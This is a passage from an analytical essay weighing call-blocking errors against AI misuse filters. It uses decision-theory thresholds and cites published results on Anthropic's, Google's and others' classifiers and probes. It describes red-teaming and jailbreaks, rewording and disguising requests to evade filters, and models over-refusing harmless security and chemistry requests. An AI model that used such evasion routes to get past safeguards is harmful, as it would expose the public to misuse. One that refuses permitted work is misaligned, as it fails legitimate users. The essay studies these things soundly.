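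The 21% is harder to interpret. ACA International treated it as a measure of error because the callers were lawful. FCC staff replied in their 2020 report, in a passage reproduced by Commsrisk, that the blocking may have matched options the customers had chosen. In a study cited by Encore Capital Group, a debt collector, 45% of calling numbers were labeled severe or high risk, although every caller had the recipient's consent. But people may consent in the small print of a loan agreement and still not want the calls, and Encore itself told the FCC that collectors typically make 17 attempts to reach a debtor before going to court. These percentages don't show how often pharmacy or school calls are wrongly blocked or labeled.

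Carriers and analytics companies reply that they stop huge numbers of unwanted calls and make few mistakes. AT&T estimated that it had blocked almost six billion calls by default since 2016. Its investigators call a number before blocking it, and blocked callers hear a message with a toll-free number for complaints. By early 2020 AT&T had received complaints about roughly 30 numbers and found 27 of them unsubstantiated. First Orion, an analytics company, concluded that about a third of the errors people reported to it were real.

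Callers' own practices explain some of the blocking. TNS blamed companies that use one number for several purposes or call at strange hours. First Orion complained that high-volume callers had been reluctant to register their numbers.

Still, the carriers were judging complaints against themselves, and a count of complaints misses most wrongly blocked calls. The recipient doesn't know about the call, and an automated dialer calling thousands of numbers may not register AT&T's message. The same weakness affects estimates that rely on customer feedback. One is the TNS figure behind the range of 0.2% to 0.3% of analysed calls in TransNexus' *FCC issues staff report on robocall blocking tools*. A law-firm article on JD Supra pointed out that even very low rates can mean a lot of harm. If AT&T wrongly blocked one in 10,000 of its six billion calls, that would be 600,000 wanted calls.

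Carriers also had an incentive to report few errors, because many were asking the FCC for a broad safe harbour, which was easier to grant if errors were rare. AT&T said it could block more aggressively with suitable protection. The reassuring figures from early 2020 therefore describe a cautious period. The safe harbours were not in place until that July, Verizon had only recently begun blocking in its network, and Sprint had not started blocking by default. Carriers and analytics companies again reported few false positives for the FCC's 2021 report, according to the Hutch Post (2021), but this was still their own account.

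Callers have not shown how often carriers block wanted calls, especially outside banking and debt collection. Carriers report low error rates, but they have not shown that these would stay low if they included unreported blocked calls. CUInsight's *Call blockers should provide redress mechanisms for legit calls* quotes the Credit Union National Association's complaint that "there is no comprehensive or reliable data" on how well blocking works.

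Better data would need an agreed definition of a blocking error. A debt collector may count every blocked lawful call as an error, while a carrier may count only blocked calls that its customer wanted. When the FCC gathered evidence for its first report, it asked how blocking tools define false positives. The rules it adopted in July 2020 made the safe harbours conditional on a process for fixing blocking errors, but did not define an error, as Faegre Drinker noted.

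## Choosing a threshold, and responses milder than a block

Even a company with complete error counts would have to decide how many false blocks to accept for each harm it prevents. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, based on how harmful each kind of error is.

### The rule for one request

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, given everything the filter knows about it. The rule also needs two costs in the same units, such as dollars:

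- C_false is how much worse off people are if the company blocks a harmless request instead of answering it.
- C_miss is how much worse off people are if the company answers a harmful request instead of blocking it.

A block does damage only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. An answer does damage only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is larger than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to:

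block when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If one miss is as bad as 999 false blocks, the threshold is 0.1%, and the company should block many requests that are almost certainly harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general principle, which is to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Elkan points out that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

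The p in the rule must be a true probability, which a classifier's score often isn't. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a request a score of 99%. If only 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, Elkan's correction for the different base rate puts the true probability at about 0.1%. Even corrected scores can be off. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) reports that a threshold found by trial on held-out data had a lower misclassification cost than the one from the formula. An AI company has few real weapons requests to use in such a trial.

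### Missed robocalls and missed weapons requests

*I used to live in Florida* (Munyaka, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Robokiller, a call-blocking company, of 54 billion spam calls in 2020 and over $3 billion in losses, or about 6 cents a call. The FCC's estimate of the benefit of stopping unwanted calls came to about 23 cents a call. If missing a wanted call costs someone $1 on average, which is only a guess, a carrier should block a call only when the probability that it is unwanted is above about 81%, using the FCC's figure, or 95%, using Robokiller's.

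For weapons help, suppose answering a harmful request adds a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. C_miss is then $1 million. If a false block costs $5 in lost time, the threshold is about 1 in 200,000. These figures are also invented, but any plausible ones would put the two thresholds very far apart.

Failing to block a weapons request differs from failing to block a scam call in the kind of harm it risks, as well as the amount. Phone fraud happens constantly, so a carrier can estimate the average loss from records, and a victim can sometimes get the money back. The country also tolerates many misses. EPIC, a privacy group, told the FCC that Americans receive more than a billion scam calls a month. Nearly all missed weapons requests would presumably lead to nothing, but one might contribute to thousands of deaths. A carrier that sets its threshold too high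 will see complaints and losses rise, while an AI company could make the same mistake for years without any sign of it.

### From the rule to a point on the curve

Each possible threshold is a point on the curve of catch rate against false-block rate. The table shows four of these points for a hypothetical filter applied to the million requests from the previous example, ten of which are harmful.

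| Threshold | False-block rate | Catch rate | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught | Extra false blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 0.05% | 80% | 500 | 8 | 63 |
| High | 0.5% | 95% | 5,000 | 9.5 | 3,000 |
| Low | 5% | 99% | 50,000 | 9.9 | 112,500 |
| None (block everything) | 100% | 100% | 999,990 | 10 | 9.5 million |

The company should keep lowering the threshold as long as the figure in the last column is smaller than C_miss ÷ C_false. It should stop at the high threshold if a miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, and go on to the low one if a miss is as bad as a million.

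In symbols, with base rate b, catch rate c and false-block rate f, the average cost per request is b × (1 − c) × C_miss + (1 − b) × f × C_false. A small reduction in the threshold adds Δc to the catch rate and Δf to the false-block rate. It lowers the average cost if:

Δc ÷ Δf > ((1 − b) ÷ b) × (C_false ÷ C_miss)

The left side is the slope of the curve. On a smooth curve that flattens as it rises, the best point is where the slope equals the right side. The slope is also a likelihood ratio, but only for the borderline requests that the change newly blocks. This ratio can be low even when the ratio for all flagged requests is high. At the low threshold, the invented filter's overall ratio is about 20, but the ratio for the newly blocked requests is below 1.

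*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example, found by chance, of movement along such a curve. Attaching a blank image to text requests made some models stricter and others looser. In one small model, refusals of harmful requests rose from 90.1% to 96.8%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, so the slope was about 0.2. The researchers used harmless requests that sounded risky, so the slope would probably be steeper on ordinary traffic.

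The tradeoff within one model doesn't necessarily hold between models, because each has its own curve. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. A high refusal rate may just mean that a model is bad at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones.

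### When the rule blocks a whole topic

If a filter can recognise virology but can't tell harmful virology requests from harmless ones, it has to treat every virology request as having the same probability of harm, the base rate. If that is 1 in 100,000, the company should answer everything when a miss costs less than 99,999 times as much as a false block, and block the whole topic when it costs more. With the invented weapons costs, a miss costs 200,000 times as much, so the company should block all of virology. Answering a million virology requests would do $10 million of expected harm, while blocking them all would do about $5 million.

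The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the filter being unable to tell harmful requests from harmless ones within the topic. If the company had a filter that caught 95% of harmful virology requests at a 0.38% false-block rate, only about 1 in 2 million of the requests it let through would be harmful. Blocking those too would make sense only if a miss did more harm than about 2 million false blocks. Anthropic chose a milder alternative to blocking a whole topic when it launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sends most biology requests to a weaker model.

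C_miss should also include only the harm that a block prevents. Elkan describes an accounting mistake in a well-known German loan dataset, whose cost table lists a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one. Refusing either customer leaves the bank with the same cash, so the table measures costs from two different starting points. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it counted all the harm from an attack against one answer, when the attacker could have found the information in a library. Anthropic avoids this by defining "uplift" as help that malicious users couldn't have got from other sources, such as search engines.

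Attackers may also reword a blocked request. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 AI models ambiguous requests, each in five wordings. On average, a model answered all five wordings safely for only 53% of the requests. For the other 47%, at least one wording drew an unsafe answer, so an attacker who tried all five would have got one. The study tested the models' own behaviour, without separate filters. A block on a whole topic is harder to get around, because the attacker has to disguise the topic as well as the purpose. Even so, a company that counts blocked requests will overestimate how many attackers it has stopped.

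C_false should include the benefits that users lose when they are blocked. Most lose a few minutes, but a doctor may treat a patient later, or a security team may leave a vulnerability unpatched overnight. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition, in which models refused 12.2% of requests. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them, and stating that the work was authorised did not remove the gap. False blocks do little harm in a competition, but during a real attack they can cause the same harm that the filter is meant to prevent.

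The next table varies the invented costs. A whole-topic block is worthwhile when the ratio is above 99,999.

| Change to the assumptions | C_miss | C_false | C_miss ÷ C_false | Block the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $5 | 200,000 | Yes |
| 60% of blocked attackers get the same help anyway | $400,000 | $5 | 80,000 | No |
| One harmless request in 10,000 is worth an extra $100,000 | $1 million | $15 | 67,000 | No |
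| Both of these | $400,000 | $15 | 27,000 | No |
| Both, and the help is ten times more useful to attackers | $4 million | $15 | 267,000 | Yes |

Ordinary corrections reverse the conclusion. It reverses again if the guess for how much one answer adds to the chance of an attack changes tenfold, and nobody can estimate that amount to within a factor of ten.

Extreme harms and extreme benefits both matter when deciding whether to block a whole topic, because the rule uses the average of the possible costs and extreme cases dominate that average. Supporters of a broad block can argue that uncertainty about harm therefore favours caution. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the help is 100 times more useful than assumed, C_miss rises about elevenfold. But a blocked researcher might have found a treatment years earlier, and counting only the extreme harms would justify blocking almost anything.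 A whole-topic block seems defensible when the topic is narrow, few harmless users need it, the help is hard to find elsewhere and no filter can yet separate the requests. It is much harder to defend for a subject as broad as biology.

### Fixing an error rate instead

Since the damage from errors is so uncertain, a company might prefer to set a maximum false-block rate and catch as much harm as it can within that limit. Researchers often do this. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), a paper on training models to refuse selectively, treats a method as fit for use only if it refuses at most 10% of harmless prompts. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets each monitor to flag the same number of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, then compares how many harmful prompts each one catches. This is a fair way to compare filters, and it doesn't require people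 to agree first on how bad a catastrophe would be.

A 10% limit on false flags may suit a research comparison but be far too loose for a live service, where it would allow 100,000 false flags per million harmless requests. Some filters can't meet even that limit. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one monitor gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless records in one set of tests, so any threshold that flagged anything would flag at least those records.

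A fixed limit also implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false block, even if no one has calculated it. With the invented filter, stopping at a 0.5% false-block rate is the best of the four choices only if a miss does as much harm as 3,000 to 112,500 false blocks. A company that believes a miss is as bad as a million false blocks shouldn't accept that limit.

A company that fears mass deaths may prefer the opposite approach, requiring a minimum catch rate, but this sets no limit on false blocks. Raising the invented filter's catch rate from 95% to 99% multiplies its false blocks by ten. The catch rate is also harder to measure than the false-block rate, because a company can test it only on attacks it knows about, whereas ordinary traffic supplies plenty of harmless requests for measuring false blocks. A limit on false blocks probably works best as a check on a threshold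 that the company has already chosen by weighing the harm from missed attacks against the harm from false blocks.

### Why topics need different thresholds

Elkan's card example shows how much the right threshold can change with the size of a payment. The bank earns 2% of a genuine payment it approves and loses the whole amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a genuine payment costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one gains $20 by helping to prevent further fraud. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 40%, and a $10,000 payment when it is above about 2%.

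Topics in AI differ far more than this. If helping with a phishing email does as much harm as 50 false blocks, the threshold for phishing is about 2%, compared with 1 in 200,000 for the invented weapons case. A single threshold of 0.1% would be 20 times too strict for phishing and 200 times too lax for weapons. But separate thresholds give attackers a reason to disguise a weapons question as something milder, so the company needs a classifier that reliably recognises the topic.

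### Comparing milder responses

A company can respond to a suspicious request with something between a block and a full answer. For each such response, let k be the share of a false block's burden that it still places on a harmless user, and let r be the share of the harm from fully answering a harmful request that it still allows. A block has k = 1 and r = 0, and a full answer has k = 0 and r = 1.

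Blocking and answering are equally good when the odds of harm are C_false to C_miss, the break-even odds. A milder response is better than blocking when the odds of harm are below (1 − k) ÷ r times the break-even odds, and better than answering when they are above k ÷ (1 − r) times the break-even odds. It can be better than both only if k + r is less than 1. The table uses invented values of k and r.

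| Response | k | r | Beats answering above | Beats blocking below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call label, if the recipient knows nothing else about the call | 0.6 | 0.4 | Never the best choice | Never the best choice |
| Call label, if the recipient can recognise many wanted calls | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 × break-even | 1.75 × break-even |
| Fallback to a model that gives a tenth of the dangerous help | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 × break-even | 7 × break-even |
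| Fallback to a model that gives most of the dangerous help | 0.3 | 0.8 | Never the best choice | Never the best choice |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 × break-even | 3 × break-even |
| Request for context | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 × break-even | 1.33 × break-even |
| Answer now, human review later | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.17 × break-even | 1.36 × break-even |

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false blocks, for example, the break-even odds of harm are 1 to 1,000. The better fallback is then preferable to blocking until the odds reach 7 to 1,000.

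### Call labels

NCTA, the cable industry's association, argues that people like labels because labels let them decide for themselves whether to answer, according to TransNexus' *Reply comments on FCC proposed robocall rules*. That works only if people have information to base the decision on. Munyaka and colleagues had 27 people spend two weeks using an app that imitated incoming calls. They answered 24% of calls with no label, 13% of those marked "Potential Spam" and 9% of those marked "Spam".

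On these figures, a "Spam" label stops about 60% of the calls that people would otherwise have answered. If it has the same effect on wanted and unwanted calls, k is about 0.6 and r is about 0.4. These add up to 1, so the label does no better than blocking 60% of the same calls at random. A label does better when recipients use their own knowledge, such as that the pharmacy promised to call today. Most of the "Spam" calls that participants answered displayed a saved contact.

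Scammers can exploit the same habit. Sherman, Bowers and colleagues (2020), in *Are You Going to Answer That?*, found that warnings cut answering by as much as 43%, but that an attacker could undo most of this by displaying a number the person knew. Authenticated caller ID, which confirms that the number is real, raised answering of harmless calls from unknown numbers by 15%. NCLC (2026), a consumer law group, warned the FCC that without strong checks, scammers can easily fake caller names and people would feel safer than they are.

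People may also go on trusting labels that are often wrong. In the Munyaka study, the "Potential Spam" label was wrong half the time and the "Spam" label was always right, but the difference in answer rates between calls with the two labels was not statistically significant. The study had so few participants that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. If the finding holds, recipients don't make up for a carrier's mistakes by ignoring its labels.

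A wrong label can do damage even when someone answers. In ACA's *The Impact of Call-blocking* (2019), debt collectors describe people who saw a scam warning and then refused to confirm their identity. Some of those people probably wanted a reason to avoid the collector, but a hospital billing office or a bank's fraud team could have the same trouble. In the Insights Association's *The FCC Should Not Require Legal Calls be Blocked and Mislabeled*, a group that included the association asked the FCC not to endorse labels such as "scam likely", and preferred descriptions such as "telemarketing" or "opinion poll". Those descriptions would help lawful callers, and recipients could combine them with what they already know, but they would be weaker warnings about a real scam.

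### Fallback and partial answers

When classifiers on Claude Fable 5 flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and Anthropic tells the user. At the launch in June 2026, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI has also used fallback, sending flagged cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post about its coding tool. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an extra automated check, which may delay the answer, and lets the user retry with a weaker model.

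A harmless user loses little from fallback if the weaker model can do the job, but a lot if they needed the stronger model's skill. Fallback protects other people only if the weaker model can't do the harm or has its own filters to prevent it. Because a company's second-best model gets better with each release, a fallback that was safe last year may now be able to complete the attack. The company therefore has to test the weaker model on the dangerous task itself, rather than only show that it is worse than the best model.

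A partial answer gives the user the safe portion of what they asked for. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. When asked for the exact wiring to ignite a firework compound from a distance, the older model o3 supplied it, while GPT-5 withheld the numbers and pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data.

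OpenAI compared the two models on 620 biology prompts, some of them harmless. Among the answers that its graders called unsafe, 42.7% of o3's could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The models differ in many other ways, so the training can't explain the whole gap. In a more controlled test, OpenAI trained one version of a smaller model to give partial answers and another to refuse, with no other differences between them. Human reviewers rated 90% of the partial-answer version's responses safe and 87% of the refusal version's. They found the partial-answer version more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal version more helpful in 30%.

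Uppaal and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Across their 20 models, 58% of vague, high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When a model turned the request into a safer task and answered that in detail, 19% of answers were unsafe. The models may have chosen vague answers for harder requests, and another AI model graded the answers. As OpenAI found, an unsafe answer can also be less harmful than a full answer would have been. But leaving out the steps isn't enough if the explanation still reveals the weak point.

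### Asking for context, and reviewing later

Some of OpenAI's block messages invite the user to rephrase, and its help page suggests a narrower request with enough context to explain the intended outcome. This takes an honest user little effort, but the explanation is weak evidence because a dishonest user can invent one. If 90% of harmless users and 60% of harmful ones give a convincing explanation, receiving one lowers the odds of harm by only a third. Asking also gives an attacker another attempt. Asking for context works better when the company can check the answer, or when the answer changes the task, as when a user who wants to fix a software flaw turns out not to need a working attack.

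The company can also answer immediately and have a person review the conversation later. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Later review does little when a single answer is dangerous, but it can help against a hacking campaign that takes weeks, because the company can close the account before the attacker finishes.

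At the 0.05% false-block rate, the million-request example produces roughly 510 flags. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 42 hours. That labor would cost little compared with most estimates of C_miss, but reviewers would be reading about 500 private conversations from people who had done nothing wrong.

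## Classifiers that make fewer errors of both kinds

Lowering the threshold raised the hypothetical filter's catch rate from 80% to 95%, but multiplied its false blocks by ten. A better classifier might catch 95% without blocking more harmless requests than before. A design is better if it lowers one error rate while the other stays fixed. Anthropic has published the most detailed record of attempts to build such classifiers.

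### The 2025 classifiers

The first Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% in the test with artificial jailbreaks. The output classifier scored each answer as the model wrote it and could stop the answer partway through. Anthropic reported that the classifiers increased compute by 23.7%.

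People attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then expanded the rules on harmless content, improved the training data and reset the thresholds. The new version let through fewer attacks from a sample of the same ones, and it refused about 1.74% of traffic. Both errors fell, so the design had improved, although the comparison favors the new version because the attackers had been working against the old one.

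The rules about harmless content listed topics such as soap production, food preservation and school laboratory work. Adding training examples based on these rules improved robustness to attacks by over 40%. The examples contain no weapons content, but they helped because Anthropic set its thresholds by limiting how many harmless requests the classifiers could block. If a classifier learns to give harmless chemistry low scores, the company can lower the threshold and catch more attacks within the same limit.

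### Was 0.38% a rise or a total?

In 5,000 random conversations, Anthropic found that the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with its classifiers than without them. That is about 19 conversations, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. The total refusal rate also includes requests that Claude itself declines. In a separate set of 1,000 chemistry conversations, for example, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, for a total of 7%.

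The confusion comes from Anthropic's 2026 paper on the next system, Constitutional Classifiers++, which gives 0.38% as the old system's refusal rate. Anthropic's post about the same work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, correctly describes the 0.38% as an increase.

The post also describes the new system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original's 0.38%, but this comparison is weak. The 0.38% is a share of conversations and came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is a share of single queries and covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons too. The thresholds also differed. In 2025 Anthropic let its classifiers block up to 5% of single-question chats in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the 2026 comparison, Anthropic rebuilt the old design with a limit of 0.1% on WildChat. The rebuilt version refused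 0.073% of live traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

### Judging the question and the answer together

Anthropic built the new system in three steps. It first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. An instruction such as "warm it gently and repeat" could belong to a recipe or a weapons protocol, and a classifier that sees only the answer can't tell which. Including the question can reduce both kinds of error, because it may show that a bland answer is dangerous or that an alarming one is a safety warning. The exchange classifier still checks the request before the model answers, so it can block a harmless question before there is an answer to show that it was harmless.

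The table shows results for all four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the old design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
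| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

From the first row to the second, the vulnerability rate and the refusal rate both fall by about half, as they should with a better design. But with only two vulnerabilities, chance could easily explain the drop in the vulnerability rate. The two systems also protected different Claude models, and the exchange classifier used a larger model to check answers than the old design did. The larger size could explain some of the gain, since Anthropic found in 2025 that larger classifiers catch more attacks at the same false-block rate.

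Telephone carriers can't copy this step. Their closest equivalent to an answer is how long people stayed on the line during a number's earlier calls.

### A cheap probe, then a stronger check

The exchange classifier was expensive, so Anthropic's next two steps were to send only suspicious exchanges to a large classifier, and then to replace the small classifier in front of it with an activation probe. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The final system works like this:

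1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the request and writes its answer, a linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds them up to get a harm score. It averages this score over recent tokens (words or parts of words), so that one odd word doesn't trigger it.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it goes above, the exchange goes to the second stage. This happened to about 5.5% of traffic.
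3. A separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, for example, the final score is −0.25.
4. If the final score is above a second threshold, the system blocks the exchange.

The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. In Anthropic's worked example with an open Google model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model.

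In December 2025 Anthropic ran the full system on live traffic as a shadow deployment, which normally means a filter scores requests without acting on them. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute, and Anthropic estimates it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got answers to all eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

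These are good results, but the last two steps mostly reduced the amount of compute the system uses. The final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it, and one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to show that it stops more attacks. Testers in the paid program didn't find a fully detailed universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the program did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Saving compute can still reduce errors indirectly, because a company that sends only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage can run a larger and more accurate classifier there.

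### The arithmetic of two stages

Consider a simple two-stage filter that blocks a request only if both stages flag it. Let c₁ and f₁ be the first stage's catch rate and false-block rate, and let c₂ and f₂ be the second stage's rates on the requests that reach it. Then:

catch rate = c₁ × c₂

false-block rate = f₁ × f₂

Values of c₂ and f₂ measured on ordinary traffic are correct here only if the two stages' errors are independent. In that case, a harmless request that the first stage wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless request to be wrongly flagged by the second.

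Suppose the first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and flags 5.5% of harmless ones, and the second stage, tested alone on all traffic, catches 96% and flags 1%. The table applies these invented rates to a million requests, ten of them harmful.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage alone | 10,000 | 9.6 |
| Both stages, independent errors | 550 | 9.5 |
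| Both stages, and the second flags 10% of the harmless requests it receives | 5,500 | 9.5 |
| Both stages, and every harmless request that fools the second also fools the first | 10,000 | 9.5 |
| Both stages, independent errors, but the first catches only 80% | 550 | 7.7 |

With independent errors, adding the first stage removes about 95% of the false blocks and still catches nearly as many harmful requests. If the two stages' false blocks overlap completely, the first stage saves compute but prevents no false blocks. In the last row, two of the ten harmful requests never reach the second stage, so even a perfect second stage would catch only eight. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. In its first two-stage version, Anthropic set that threshold to flag the vast majority of its known attacks.

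Anthropic's final system combines the scores from the probe and the classifier instead of requiring two separate flags, so a high probe score can outweigh a classifier score that leans slightly towards harmless. The second stage still never checks an exchange that the probe lets through, although the probe has more chances to flag the exchange as the answer grows.

Independent errors are hard to achieve. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently prompted copies of the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and shows that the second adds nothing if it always repeats the first one's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem when a cheap AI grader passed its less confident decisions to a stronger one. The pair could beat the stronger grader alone only where the cheap one was right and the stronger one wrong, and each test with a graded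 scale had at most 14 such cases.

Anthropic has some evidence that its two stages differ more than that. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. But these exchanges came from people trying to get harmful answers, so they provide little evidence about false blocks. The probe and the classifier were trained on similar data, and both may well give a toxicology student's question a high score.

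A second stage is more useful when it adds new evidence. AT&T's investigators call a number before blocking it, which can give them information that the calling pattern doesn't contain. An AI company's second classifier usually analyzes the same conversation more thoroughly.

### What a refusal rate on live traffic measures

Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% figure as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that were refused, including correct refusals. If a tenth of the refusals were correct, the false-block rate would be about 0.045%, which is only slightly lower.

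A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate in some subjects. If chemistry and biology questions made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the flags, the filter would block 5% of those questions while refusing only 0.05% of traffic. The 2025 classifiers were uneven in this way. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. Anthropic found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of the mistakes probably occur because small models handle advanced chemistry poorly. The 2026 probe, used alone, also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

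The rate can also fall without the filter improving. If blocked chemists take their questions elsewhere, the filter will refuse a smaller share of the remaining traffic. A shadow deployment avoids this problem unless another filter has already driven those users away.

### Results from other developers

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested probes for cyberattack requests separately on different kinds of traffic. This work informed the probes now running in Google's Gemini models. The chosen probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short harmful prompts and 42% of harmful prompts that another AI model had rewritten to disguise them. These rates are much worse than Anthropic's headline figures, but cyberattack requests are unusually hard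 to tell from legitimate security work.

The Google team also found a case where changing a probe's design clearly improved the trade-off. One standard probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of harmful requests in very long ones. Another type caught nearly all of them but wrongly flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. The chosen probe, which looks for the most suspicious short stretch of text, missed 3% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Training on long prompts reduced both errors slightly but cost 22 times as much.

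Unlike Anthropic's, Google's two-stage design accepts the probe's decision when the score is very high or very low, and sends only the uncertain cases to a larger model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. "Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. That may suit common, moderate misuse, but a company worried about mass deaths would want a weighting closer to the reverse.

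Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, but its false-flag rate depended heavily on the traffic. Alfano and colleagues found that it flagged 5.4% of the deliberately difficult harmless traces in their test, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions at the same threshold. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that the team used as a text classifier, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks when held to the same limit on false flags among the difficult harmless traces. On single requests, though, Kimi K3 and two similar models did better than the probe at low false-flag rates. The probe was trained on long sessions of AI agents at work, so its advantage may not carry over to other uses.

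In a replay of recorded attacks that had succeeded against Reflection's model, the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. Even so, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks. Kramár and colleagues say their own probes do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

Companies that rely on older open classifiers may face a much worse trade-off. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested such models on harmful prompts about finance, medicine and law, with the false-block rate held at 1%. Meta's original Llama Guard caught 38% of them, Llama Guard 2 caught 23% and Llama Guard 3 caught 36%.

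## Redrawing the boundary: biology and cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable

The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 looked for a short list of weapons topics. In June the company launched a model whose filters covered most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity, and it spent the following months narrowing them. Telephone carriers had started by blocking numbers that nobody should be using and only later blocked calls by score. They could begin with the near-certain cases because a missed robocall usually does little harm, whereas Anthropic thought a missed biology request might be catastrophic.

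### A broad filter at launch

Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, but with extra filters. These filters sent flagged requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it broadened the filter because well-resourced groups might want help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, and a short list of forbidden topics is little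 use when dangerous and useful questions look the same. The cybersecurity filter was also broad, covering writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving between machines.

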